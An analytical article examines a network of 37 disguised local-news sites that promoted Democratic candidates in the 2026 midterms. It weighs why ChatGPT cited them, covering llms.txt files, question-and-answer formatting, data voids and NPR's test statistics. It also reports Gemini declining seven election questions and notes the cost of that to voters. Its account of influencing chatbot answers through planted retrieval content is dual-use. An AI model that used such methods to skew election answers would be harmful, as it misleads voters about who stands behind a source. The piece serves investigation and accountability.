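In welcoming a long list of AI crawlers, the Beacon looked more like a software company than a newspaper. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. When reputable sites named an AI crawler, they blocked it completely 98.4% of the time and, based on the paper's figures, gave it full access about 0.3% of the time.

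Real newsrooms could have helped the network by blocking AI crawlers, which would have left ChatGPT with fewer competing pages. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, and the share blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. But they most often blocked GPTBot, and blocking a training crawler need not affect search. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, since it is only a request. Anyone can read the robots.txt files of WMUK, WKZO and the Kalamazoo Gazette, so this explanation would be easy to check for the Michigan race. Bot Mutiny does not mention such a check.

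### llms.txt

An llms.txt file typically has a title, a short summary and links to a site's main pages. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI companies Answer.AI and fast.ai, proposed the format in 2024 to help language models navigate a site without processing all its code. The file does not grant or refuse access. It could help a crawler find pages, but crawlers can also find them through ordinary links, and the Beacon had only 16 articles.

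Alisha Ukani correctly told NPR that most websites have no llms.txt file. In July 2026, Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, requested the file from millions of sites and received a text file from 11.7% of them (*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026). Other counts vary with the kind of site. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) found the file on 28% of sites that used an analytics product from Ahrefs, a marketing software company, but Ahrefs customers know more about search marketing than most site owners. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a September count that confirmed the file on 830 of 10,000 high-ranking sites and got no clear result for 4,211 others.

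Many owners may not know that they have one. About two thirds of the files Common Crawl collected came from a template, and the website builder Wix alone produced 41%. All in One SEO, a plugin with about three million installations, creates the file by default, according to webhosting.today. The network's operator could have published 37 of these files by installing one plugin. The files might show whether a plugin made them, because several plugins include their name and version number in the files they create. Bot Mutiny describes files that listed each site's articles. That would be unusual for Wix, whose files typically contain three links, but either a plugin or a person could have written such a list.

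AI search systems rarely request llms.txt. In the Ahrefs logs, 97% of about 38,000 files received no requests in May 2026. Crawlers used to answer live search queries, such as OAI-SearchBot, made 233 requests to the rest. Claude Code, a programming tool, fetched the file more often than any AI search crawler, which fits the view of Google's John Mueller that llms.txt is a "temporary crutch" for coding tools. If the network's files were typical, all 37 together would have received about one request from an AI search crawler every four or five months, and NPR ran its test after five weeks.

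Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?* reports a similar result from 6,455 sites, although the company makes an llms.txt plugin and would benefit from the opposite finding. OpenAI's crawlers were among the most likely to request the file, but even the crawler that did so most often requested it on only a small fraction of the sites it visited. Qian and colleagues also describe a test in which someone gave 15 AI tools a web page's address three times each, and none requested the site's llms.txt file. A separate analysis of nearly 300,000 domains found no sign that AI systems cited sites with the file more often. ChatGPT may still have read the Beacon's file, but that would have been unusual.

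### Questions, answers and the "news article" label

Bot Mutiny does not quote any of the network's question-and-answer articles, but an invented example would be a page headed "What would Sean McCann do about housing costs?", followed by a paragraph answering exactly that question. The format could affect retrieval, when the search software compares pages with its queries, and could also make a passage easier for the model to use.

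The most detailed evidence comes from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), a study of more than 158,000 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave to commercial questions over 90 days, mostly about home internet in the United States. Marketers often advise clients to add a block of frequently asked questions to their pages. On the same website, pages with such a block received 3.4% fewer citations than pages without one, a difference small enough to be chance. Across websites, pages with the block received 18.1% more citations, but that difference also reflects the popularity of the sites, because widely cited websites use these blocks more.

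Chen and Koudas found much the same for structured data, which is probably what NPR saw in the Beacon's source code. Structured data describes a page in code that visitors do not see, for example by labeling it as a recipe, a product or a news article. It could affect how a search engine classifies the page when indexing it. Publishers write these labels themselves, and publishing software can add them automatically. In the study, pages with structured data had 7.5% more citations than pages without it when compared across websites, but 5.3% fewer when compared within the same website, and the second difference could again be chance. Chen and Koudas did not test news labels separately, but their results give little reason to think that the label got the Beacon cited.

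An earlier study, *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025), called structured page features "a key determinant" of whether an AI search engine cites a page. The newer study is stronger evidence on this point because it separates a page's features from the standing of its website.

Pages were cited more often when their text closely matched the question. Chen and Koudas measured how well the best-matching paragraph on each page fitted the questions in their set. Among pages on the same website, those in roughly the top sixth for this match had 15.5% more citations than average pages. For pages on third-party sites, such as news and review sites, the difference was 25.7%.

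For ChatGPT alone, a better paragraph was associated with 9.5% more citations, but a better title made no difference. This is likely because ChatGPT rewrites a question before it searches. When the researchers put their questions to the model through OpenAI's developer interface, which shows the searches, it produced about four short queries per question and kept only 43% of the original words. It then ranked pages more by meaning than by the words they shared with the query. The network would therefore gain little from using a voter's exact words in a headline, but could gain more from a paragraph that answers the question directly. The question-and-answer format probably helped mainly by making the writer, human or AI, get to the point.

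Data from the developer interface also showed that ChatGPT's citations depended heavily on its search results. ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked between 11th and 20th. Among pages on the same website, how often and how high a page appeared in the search results explained 32% of the variation in citations, while all the page features together explained 2.8%.

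For the same queries, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results. ChatGPT could therefore retrieve a new site often even if people using Google never saw it, which is close to what NPR found.

The exact percentages may not apply to election questions. Chen and Koudas used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, through the developer interface, which may search differently from the ChatGPT that voters use. OpenAI may also handle political subjects differently from broadband prices.

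### The simpler explanation

The network could have earned its citations just by filling data voids, which takes no llms.txt file or special code. This explanation fits the research on matching. Chen and Koudas compared pages that chatbots had cited with pages on the internet providers' websites that chatbots had never cited. The same increase in how well a paragraph matched the questions was associated with 11.9 times higher odds of being cited at all.

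A page that fills a gap in the available information may matter more for obscure people than for famous ones. The researchers also studied a small market for business software, where ChatGPT's model had little information about most of the companies. The odds that ChatGPT named one of these companies were about 40 times higher when it cited a third-party page that mentioned the company. For well-known internet providers, the odds were only about four times higher, because ChatGPT often named them from its training data. City council candidates are much more like the software companies, so a site such as the Wolverine State Report that covered them could have had considerable influence over whether and how ChatGPT described them.

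The local-news disguise may have mattered less to ChatGPT than to voters. In one of Chen and Koudas's experiments, the model ranked products with and without seeing who had published the supporting articles. Revealing the publishers' names changed the rankings only 1.3 times as much as repeating the same question did. If the model treats political sources similarly, the name Kalamazoo Beacon would have had little effect on ChatGPT's comparison of McCann and Huizenga, though it could still have reassured a voter who glanced at the link.

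Data voids do not fully explain the citations, because ChatGPT had other material on McCann to choose from, and it is unclear why its search preferred the Beacon. An experiment could test whether the technical features matter by publishing the same articles on several new sites, some with the features and some without, then asking ChatGPT the same questions many times. The repetition would be necessary because two runs of the same question on the same day shared only about 15% of their cited pages in Chen and Koudas's data. For now, the close match between articles and questions is a more likely reason for the citations than the technical files.

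### What the features suggest about intent

These features can be evidence that the operator wanted chatbots to cite the sites, even if ChatGPT never used them. But every feature could have another origin. A plugin can create the llms.txt file, a website template can supply the list of crawlers, and voter guides used questions and answers long before chatbots existed.

The operator very probably wanted chatbots to find the articles, though no one has published a contract, an invoice or a message that would confirm it. The sites' features are more persuasive evidence of this together than separately. The repeated sentences also support it, because they would be tedious for a human reader but would give a search system a close match for many different questions.

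Making a site easy for chatbots to use is not suspicious in itself. Businesses pay for the same service under the names "generative engine optimization" and "answer engine optimization". According to Search Engine Journal, Google considers both "still SEO", or search engine optimisation, the long-established practice of getting pages to rank well. Practical Ecommerce reports that Google also tells site owners they do not need llms.txt files or "AI-friendly" writing. The network's operator seems to have followed common marketing advice, including some that Google rejects.

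### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website built for Israel in 2026 that looks like a think tank, used several of the same techniques. In this case, the people behind the site described their purpose. 404 Media reported that it has an llms.txt file and published more than 100 articles in less than a month, all with questions as headlines, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?"

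Piro, an American advertising firm, runs Hanover on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency. It sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". Co-founder Daniel Rosenberg said on LinkedIn that Piro looks for places where a client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and then strengthens the signals that shape how AI explains it. In effect, Piro finds and fills data voids for its clients. Nobody has found a comparable statement about the 37 sites, so their purpose is still inferred from how they looked and what they published.

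Unlike the 37 sites, Hanover also discloses its backing. A notice at the bottom of every page names Piro, which has registered as a foreign agent and filed copies of the articles with the Justice Department. Piro's filings include invoices for $900,000 and $100,000, although the larger one also covered work such as audience research and scriptwriting.

404 Media did not measure whether chatbots cited Hanover, so the money and the stated purpose do not show that the method worked. Hanover also faces much stronger competition than the Beacon did. Its questions concern one of the most heavily covered conflicts in the world, and a chatbot searching for an answer will find news reports, court documents and United Nations studies. The Beacon had to compete only with other online material about a state senator's views on affordability.

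## How often did ChatGPT cite the sites, and how strong is the test?

NPR drafted 37 questions and put each once to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Nothing indicates that NPR wrote one question for each of the network's 37 sites. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 of its answers, 17 of which cited a site posing as a local news outlet and two a state-level site. Gemini cited none of the sites, and none appeared on the first page of Google's results.

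One question was "Which House candidates in [Michigan's 4th Congressional District] care about affordability?" ChatGPT listed Sean McCann, a Democrat, first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The question seems to favor this kind of answer, because nearly any candidate in 2026 would claim to care about affordability. The amount of detail they have published is an easy way to tell them apart, but supporters with a website can add as much as they like.

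NPR also asked about five Michigan city council candidates whom the Wolverine State Report covered, and ChatGPT cited that site in all five answers. It is unclear whether these answers are among the 19. If they are, ChatGPT cited the network in 14 of its other 32 answers, or 44%, and the rate for House races alone was probably a little under half.

### How precise is "about half"?

Nineteen of 37 is 51%, but with so few questions, chance alone could have moved the figure a lot. The 95% Wilson interval, a common measure of this uncertainty, gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the observed one, here about 36% to 67%. It contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of questions.

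That range would be right if NPR had drawn its questions at random from everything voters ask about these races, but NPR wrote them itself, and several probably concerned the same candidate. If ChatGPT finds the Beacon when asked about McCann's housing policy, it will probably also find it when asked about his health policy, so the second answer adds little information. Suppose, for illustration, that the 37 questions covered 15 races and that the answers within each race always matched. The 37 answers would then give about as much information as answers to 15 independent questions, and the interval would widen to roughly 29% to 74%.

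The choice of questions matters more than their number. NPR ran its test after VisionHeight had identified the network, and every example in Bot Mutiny's account concerns a candidate the network covered. If all 37 questions did, 51% is how often ChatGPT cited the network when asked about those candidates. The rate for election questions in general would be far lower. The ten candidate news sites covered ten of the 435 House races. If ChatGPT cited them in half of its answers about those races and never in others, they would appear in about 1% of answers about a randomly chosen House race.

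A different but equally reasonable set of 37 questions might also have produced a noticeably different rate. The network's articles each covered a single issue, such as housing or taxes, so a question about a candidate's position on an issue had a good chance of closely matching one of them, while a question about where to vote did not.

NPR may also have missed some citations, because VisionHeight had found more of the operation's sites by mid-October. If NPR counted only links to the original 37, it would not have counted an answer that cited only a newly discovered site.

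A single site can reach a substantial rate without questions tailored to it, as the Ballot Brief did with 22% in The Washington Post's test of ChatGPT. The network's rate in NPR's test was 51%, but NPR counted links to any of 37 sites, while the Post counted links to only one. The two news organisations' questions probably differed too much for a closer comparison.

### One run per question

NPR acknowledged that asking a chatbot the same question again can produce a significantly different answer. The language model chooses its words partly at random, and it may also write different search queries and receive different pages. Asking each question only once makes the individual answers less informative, but it does not bias the overall rate, because random differences should roughly cancel out across 37 questions.

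The 51% could mean that ChatGPT cites the network every time for about half of the questions and never for the rest, or that it cites the network about half the time for every question. In the first case, a voter who asks about affordability in Kalamazoo will get the Beacon every time. In the second, two neighbours who ask the same thing may get different sources. Asking each question only once can't show which of these patterns, or what mixture of them, produced the 51%.

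The Wolverine State Report's perfect record has the same problem. ChatGPT cited the site in all five answers, but the Wilson interval for the true rate goes down to about 57%. ChatGPT probably cited the site for most questions about those candidates, which is remarkable for a new website, though it may not have done so every time.

Answers can also change over weeks, as companies update their models and search indexes. In The Washington Post's tests, Anthropic's chatbot Claude initially relied on voter guides from established nonprofits. In the second round, it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief, according to the article that Werdmuller quotes. NPR tested ChatGPT for two days, less than two weeks before the election. That was a good time to test because many voters were making up their minds, but the results cannot show how often ChatGPT cited the network in September or on Election Day.

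It is also unclear whether NPR used a paid or free account, whether it was logged in, and what location ChatGPT had for the user. A chatbot may use a person's location and earlier conversations when it answers, so a Kalamazoo voter who regularly asks ChatGPT about politics might have seen different links.

### From a citation to a vote

For the network to win a vote through ChatGPT, a voter had to ask a relevant question, one of the network's articles had to influence the answer, and the voter had to believe the answer and vote differently because of it. NPR supplied the questions and counted links, so its test covers only part of the second step.

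Even there, a link is imperfect evidence, because chatbots sometimes cite sources that do not support what they write. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a study for The New York Times that found this problem in between 37% and 56% of answers, depending on the model, from Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. That study used general questions and a Google product, so the rate for ChatGPT's election answers could be quite different. The source does seem to have mattered in the McCann answer, since the Beacon published the kind of policy detail that ChatGPT praised.

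NPR's count also gives the same weight to every answer with at least one link to the network. A voter who gets ten links, one of them to the Beacon, is better off than one who gets only the Beacon. The first situation may be common, because ChatGPT averaged 10.2 links per answer in States United's tests. In NewsGuard's September audit of seven chatbots, a partisan site was the only source named in the text of 13 of 168 answers (7.7%), Novaknown reports, compared with 81 answers that cited such a site anywhere.

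Novaknown also points out that NewsGuard did not measure whether voters believed the answers or changed their votes. NPR did not measure this either. An experiment could do so by showing some voters an answer based on the Beacon and others an answer based on WMUK's reporting, then asking both groups about the candidates. The 19 citations show that the network's sites were cited in ChatGPT's answers, but not whether they influenced voters.

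### Google's results

Gemini declined to answer seven of the 37 questions and did not link to the network in the other 30. Google search showed none of the sites on its first page, and AI Overview did not mention them.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Gemini and ChatGPT. Even if all seven questions that Gemini declined were among the 19 for which ChatGPT cited the network, both chatbots answered the other 12, and only ChatGPT cited it. Gemini was never the only one to cite it. If the two had been equally likely to cite the network, a split as lopsided as 12 to 0 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. This calculation treats the questions as independent, which they were not, but the gap is wide enough that chance would remain an unlikely explanation even if the questions overlapped a good deal.

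A few weeks earlier, however, at least one of the sites had ranked high on Google. VisionHeight's report showed that in early October it appeared on the first page of results, above Ballotpedia, a widely used online encyclopedia of American elections. Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation "in this instance" and had taken "swift action". He did not specify in that statement which policy the site broke or whether Google acted against that site alone or the whole network.

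Bot Mutiny does not give the date of Google's action, which matters for interpreting NPR's test. VisionHeight published its report on October 14, eight days before NPR began. If Google removed or demoted the sites during those eight days, NPR tested Google's products after a cleanup and ChatGPT before one. The comparison would then reflect how quickly each company responded more than whose search was harder to fool.

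Thompson also said that Google's AI features rely on its search ranking systems, which the company designed to "show high quality content and block spam and abuse". If so, one change to the search rankings could have removed the network from Google search, AI Overview and Gemini, and the three clean results would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

NewsGuard's audit gives another reason to doubt that Google's systems generally keep local-news lookalikes out. According to Novaknown, Gemini cited at least one partisan lookalike in 41.7% of its answers and ChatGPT in 70.8%, which is 10 and 17 of the 24 answers from each. Gemini did better, but by much less than in NPR's test. At least some of the sites in NewsGuard's audit were older and had known backers, whereas the 37 sites were five weeks old when NPR asked about them. Google may have ranked the 37 low because they were new,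 or because it had already acted against them. Either would explain the zero in NPR's test better than a general ability to recognise imitation newspapers.

Gemini's seven refusals also have a drawback. A chatbot that declines to answer can't pass on a partisan article, but it can't tell voters which candidates are running either. Voters can turn to a newspaper or public radio station for a House race, but they may find very little else to read about a city council race.

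### OpenAI's reply and the repeat test

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told NPR that ChatGPT's search tools "cite from a range of sources" so that people can explore them and "make their own judgements". This defence would be stronger if ChatGPT gave people what they need to judge a source. NPR's reporters could not find out who published the Beacon, even with the help of two forensic analysts, so a voter who clicked on the link had little chance of finding out. NewsGuard's audit found that chatbots rarely help with this.

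Evans added that OpenAI acts to improve its model's responses when people bring issues to its attention. After receiving this reply, NPR ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon in all five answers. So at that point, either OpenAI had not acted on the Beacon or its changes had not worked for this query.

Five runs are few, and NPR apparently repeated a question already known to produce a link to the Beacon, so the result does not apply to the other 36 sites. Still, it is striking that the Beacon appeared in all five runs, because the cited pages overlapped so little between runs in Chen and Koudas's study. The Beacon must have ranked very well for the query, probably because few other pages answered it as directly.

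ChatGPT's description of McCann was less consistent. All five answers had the Beacon among their sources, but only some still credited McCann with the most detailed affordability plan. This suggests that ChatGPT's comparison of the candidates was not a settled conclusion from the evidence. A voter who asked once could not have known that asking again might produce a different answer.

NPR reported that it was unclear what OpenAI had changed since learning about the sites. No account of a later change has come to light, from OpenAI or from anyone who retested ChatGPT. OpenAI could have dropped the sites from its search results without announcing it. Google's reply was more specific and mentioned a violation and an action, but it also lacked the details an outsider would need to check it.

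OpenAI made other preparations for the midterms. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, says OpenAI and Anthropic each formed a partnership with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information. This can give chatbots reliable dates, deadlines and polling places. It would help much less with questions that have no official answer, such as which candidate has the better plan for the cost of living.

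### Two larger studies of election answers

ISD and States United each collected far more answers in 2026 than NPR did, but they asked mainly about how to vote, while NPR asked about candidates. Their results look more reassuring than NPR's. ISD found that ChatGPT's model relied overwhelmingly on government websites, and States United found no factual errors in its main round of tests.

| | NPR | ISD | States United |
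|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | October 22–23, 2026 | June 2026 | January–February 2026 (main round) |
| Size | 37 questions, each put to three products | 2,400 answers from six models | 402 answers from two products |
| Subject | Candidates | Voting rules and disputed claims about elections | Voting rules and lists of candidates |
| Main measure | Links to the network | Accuracy and completeness | Accuracy, completeness and referral to official sites |
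| ChatGPT | 51% of answers cited the network | 89% of English answers on voting rules were accurate and complete | No factual errors; 39.4% of answers mentioned a state election site |
| Google | No links from Gemini, and none on the first page of search | 84% of Gemini's English answers on voting rules were accurate and complete | No factual errors; 55.6% of written summaries mentioned a state election site |

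ISD chose ten states, including Michigan, Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina. For each state it wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five that contained a false or misleading claim, then asked every model all of them once in English and once in Spanish. A language model compared the chatbots' answers on voting rules with full answers that ISD's researchers had already prepared from official sources, and seven analysts then coded the chatbots' answers by hand. Across the six models, 71% of the English answers about voting rules were accurate and complete. The analysts judged that 12% could seriously mislead a voter because they were wrong or out of date.

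In ISD's test, government websites made up 60% of all citations in answers about voting rules, and 95% of the citations in such answers from GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that ISD tested. ISD concluded that no model "showed a propensity to cite partisan sources". At first sight, this seems to conflict with NPR's finding that ChatGPT linked to disguised campaign material in half of its answers.

The subject of the questions probably accounts for most of the difference. When a voter asks how to register in Michigan, a search can easily find the state's page with the answer, but no state publishes a page on which House candidate cares most about affordability. ISD saw a similar shift. When the questions were about disputed claims, the government's share of GPT-5.5's English citations fell to 66%, and news media supplied 26%. The models were also less reliable on claims that journalists had checked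 less often. All but one failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, although they handled well-known stories of past election fraud much better. ISD warned that its results might not extend to obscure or very local claims.

ISD finished collecting answers in June and States United in February, before the network's sites went up on September 15. Neither group could have found a link to the sites, even if it had asked about Sean McCann, so their studies cannot contradict NPR's count.

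ISD tested five of its six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that companies add to their public apps. The two smaller studies, by NPR and States United, used ChatGPT itself, so in this respect they are closer to what voters see. States United used the free version without logging in, as a casual user might.

States United ran a first round in the autumn of 2025, with 497 answers about registration and election dates in six states. Verifiable errors appeared in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from Google's AI. There were none in the second round, early in 2026. The researchers cautioned that the answers were often incomplete even when accurate. They also found that the chatbots were inconsistent in referring voters to official sites, except when asked about the nearest polling place. ChatGPT mentioned a state election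 site in 88.2% of its answers to that question, compared with 33.6% for the other questions, because it had no way to identify the voter's precinct and had to send them to the state's lookup tool.

Around February 2, partway through the study, Google's AI Overview began answering the researchers' election questions with lists of links instead of written summaries, although summaries returned on some later days. The share of answers that mentioned a state election site in the text fell to zero because there was no longer any text. A two-day test like NPR's could easily fall entirely before or after such a change without anyone noticing.

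The rate of errors in election answers depends heavily on what researchers ask and what they count as a mistake. States United found no errors in early 2026, and ISD found that 6% of English answers on voting rules were inaccurate, not counting outdated answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) says that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reported at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers to election questions. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures, the failure rate was 90%.

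NPR's 51% is not an error rate. An answer can cite the Beacon and still describe McCann's voting record correctly, and ISD found no clear relationship between the kinds of sources a model cited and how accurately it answered questions about voting rules. An accuracy score also wouldn't show whether a cited site hid its sponsor.

States United's questions about who was running are the closest match to NPR's. In that study, ChatGPT usually left out some of the candidates for governor, though that result may rest on as few as 18 answers, judging by the breakdown by state. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions, linking to it an average of 5.6 times per answer about governor's races. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors can see and reverse the changes, and an article on a governor's race attracts many readers. Few city council candidates have a Wikipedia article. When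 NPR asked about five city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report.

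## Who ran the sites, and who paid for them?

NPR could not find or reach whoever operated the 37 sites, according to Bot Mutiny. JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the network promoted, told NPR that she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party organisation that works to elect Democrats to the House, said in a phone call that it was not involved. Sean McCann did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

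Three super PACs did not respond either. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. House Majority PAC supports Democrats in House races, American Bridge 21st Century is best known for its research on Republican candidates, and Tomorrow Together campaigns for AI regulation. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the last group was spending $2.5 million on advertisements against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas.

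An organisation's failure to answer NPR's questions is not evidence that it was involved in the sites. NPR was reporting in the last weeks of a campaign, when press officers are busy, and an organisation with no connection to the sites gains little by appearing in a story about them. Most of the organisations that journalists linked to earlier lookalike sites also ignored questions, but journalists had contacted them because of existing evidence of a link, so those cases can't show how often uninvolved organisations stay silent.

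The denials carry a little more weight, because Mendoza and the DCCC would look worse if someone later proved them false. But Mendoza could answer only for her own campaign, and an outside group could have promoted her without telling her. Super PACs have a legal reason not to share their plans with candidates, because they aren't allowed to coordinate their spending with campaigns. The DCCC could speak for its own staff, but perhaps not for every consultant who also works for it.

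### News since October 30

Two days after NPR published its story, Smith wrote that the people running the network "remain unidentified". On December 6, 2026, a news search for later coverage returned only copies of NPR's story. That search could easily have missed a complaint to a regulator or a site going offline.

Some lookalike sites disappear after an election. The Main Street Sentinel, a site that promoted Democrats in Michigan in 2022, ran for less than a year. The last working copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, dates from February 8, 2023, according to CJR's *One super-PAC’s curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi–news site* (2024).

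Exposure can also take a site offline. In *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, Payne (2026) investigated the South Florida Standard for the Florida Trib, a news site. The Standard's journalists were AI inventions with fake headshots and made-up biographies. Four months later, Payne's follow-up, *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), reported that the Standard was offline and its web address now led to the Trib's investigation.

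If the operator of the 37 sites takes them down, the registry and certificate records will survive, but any clues in the pages could be lost unless someone has saved copies. Records of what ChatGPT cited may exist elsewhere. NOTUS reported that two former analytics chiefs of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built Caucus AI, a tool that stores chatbots' answers about candidates and the sources they cited. If it covered these races, its archive might show when ChatGPT began giving voters links to the sites, though it would not identify the operator.

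Most of the 37 domain names will probably come up for renewal on September 15, 2027, because people usually register names for a year at a time. A renewal might mean the operator wants to use the sites in another election, though many registrars renew names automatically. If the names lapse, anyone can buy them.

### Who might have built them

The sites could be the work of a group allied with the campaigns, a consultant with several clients, a partisan working alone, a company demonstrating a product, or someone who wanted to embarrass Democrats. NPR's findings do not rule out any of these, though they fit some better than others.

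An allied group would have had an obvious motive, because a party committee or super PAC would focus its effort on competitive House races. About six months before the election, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists and found that one such group, American Bridge, was among the few organisations whose leaders said publicly that they were trying to influence chatbots' answers. Kelsie Taggart, a vice president there, said it started a serious push in 2025 to publish its research on Republicans in a form that chatbots could use more easily. Some operatives suspected that other organisations were doing similar work without talking about it.

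This makes American Bridge a natural group for a reporter to call, but it does not connect the group to the network. The work Taggart described was about Republicans' records, while the Kalamazoo Beacon wrote only about a Democrat. Forecasters publish lists of competitive districts, so anyone could have picked ten of them. The articles about smaller offices are harder to explain, because a committee that exists to win the House has little reason to pay for coverage of judges and city council candidates. An allied group with wider interests, such as one that endorses candidates at every level, would fit better.

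A consultant with several clients would also explain the mix of offices, and companies were already selling this kind of work in 2026. The firm Visigent prepared a presentation for Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate in Massachusetts, that proposed hundreds of policy pages and regular checks of chatbots' answers about him, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Reuters did not establish that the campaign accepted. The number of pages proposed is similar to the 460 that VisionHeight counted in the larger version of the network, but EconoTimes does not suggest that Visigent offered to disguise them as local news.

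Democratic consultants also advised campaigns on chatbots, and their public advice did not require disguised websites. The public relations firm Orchestra, which commissioned the estimate of 650,000 political prompts a week, urged campaigns to improve their own websites. Its study found that chatbots repeatedly returned to the issue pages of Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, because they were "detailed" and "clearly labeled", NOTUS reported. A consultant who built imitation newspapers would have taken a risk that campaigns avoid by using their own pages, presumably in the hope that voters or chatbots would give more weight to a site that seemed independent.

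Mendoza's denial counts against the version of the consultant theory in which ten campaigns each bought a pair of sites. If her denial was accurate, someone other than her campaign paid for at least that pair. The Wolverine State Report doesn't fit this version well either, because five city council candidates shared the site and it would be odd to sell it to each of them separately. A consultant working for one or two outside groups fits both facts better.

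One person could also have done all of it. The South Florida Standard belonged to a national network of fake local news sites, and Payne and the podcast *Question Everything* identified the man behind it. His sites used AI to rewrite articles from real newsrooms, so his case offers little evidence about who would promote Democrats.

Getting a chatbot to repeat a message can also take very little skill. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic information about the campaign and missed its focus on small businesses. Lloyd published a page of questions and answers on the campaign website. Chatbots later connected Lloyd's personal history with those policy goals, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), and Lloyd said it had been easier than expected. A partisan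 working in their spare time could have tried the same thing for dozens of candidates. That person would be both operator and funder, and the only payment to trace might be the bill for the domain names.

A company might have built the network to show customers that it could get new websites into chatbots' answers. Races from Congress down to city council would make a good demonstration because the amount of other material online varies so much between them. This explanation fits the politics less well, because a network that promoted mostly Democrats would put off Republican customers, unless the company worked only for one side. Potential customers would also have to see the demonstration for it to be useful, so people outside the company would probably know about it and could come forward.

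An opponent of the Democrats could have built the sites hoping someone would expose them. Exposure did bring unfriendly coverage, including Smith's article on a conservative blog two days before the election. But this plan would have depended on VisionHeight, or someone like it, finding the sites in time, and until then the sites would have helped Democrats in close races. A saboteur would also have had good reason to plant something worse, such as an invented quotation or false evidence linking the sites to the DCCC, but Bot Mutiny describes neither.

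The content of the sites suggests that whoever ran them wanted these Democrats to win, or was working for someone who did. It does little to show whether that was an allied group, a consultant or a lone partisan. The cost does not help much either, because all three could have afforded a network this cheap.

The full list of candidates might help more. Any two Democratic groups are likely to overlap on the ten House races, but they are much less likely to pick the same judges and city council candidates. If those local names closely matched one organisation's endorsements or one consultant's client list, investigators would have a lead.

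### Star Spangled Media and the open portal

The Main Street Sentinel's listed publisher was Star Spangled Media, a company formed in New York in February 2022. Its only listed officer was a registered agent, a service that receives legal documents for businesses. The Sentinel spent about $1.4 million from an undisclosed source on Facebook and Instagram ads, which appeared more than 100 million times, almost always in Michigan.

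Two years later, CJR found that Forward Majority Action, a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures, had cited the Sentinel 69 times in leaflets for Michigan voters. The group's file names and the Sentinel's web addresses also used the same codes for districts, such as "HD83" for House District 83. The shared codes may point to a link, but they are obvious abbreviations, and CJR said it did not know of any connection between the group and the Sentinel.

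There is better evidence about another Star Spangled Media site, the Morning Mirror, which launched in 2024. SBDigital, the agency that managed the site's ads, had left parts of its client portal open to the public. Columbia Journalism Review found draft ads for the Mirror there, 22 of which used images with file names beginning "FwdMaj". The agency had posted 46 of 53 ads before the Mirror published the articles they were supposed to promote.

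The Mirror hid its authors' names from readers but left them in the code of its pages. The code for the first three articles listed the name David Cohen, which is also the name of a co-founder of Forward Majority. The code for almost all the later articles listed the name of SBDigital's director of creative design.

The choice of districts also suggested a link to Forward Majority. The Mirror's advertisements promoted candidates in 34 legislative districts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 29 of these were among Forward Majority's 31 published targets in the three states. The states have 533 legislative districts, so a random choice of 34 would include about two of the targets. The overlap is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, because any group trying to win a legislature for Democrats would concentrate on the same few close districts. The file names are better evidence,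 since there is no reason for an unrelated group's name to appear in them. Even so, Columbia Journalism Review wrote only of apparent ties, and neither Forward Majority nor SBDigital replied to its questions.

The 37 sites are unlikely to have an open advertising portal unless their operator also bought advertisements, and Bot Mutiny mentions none. Hidden author names, image file names and upload times are more promising leads. NPR looked at the Beacon's source code, but an identifying detail could be on any of the hundreds of other pages. Reporters could also search for leaflets and campaign advertisements that quoted the Beacon or the Wolverine State Report. Few people had heard of these sites, so whoever quoted them might have a link to the operator, although a campaign worker could also have found them through ChatGPT.

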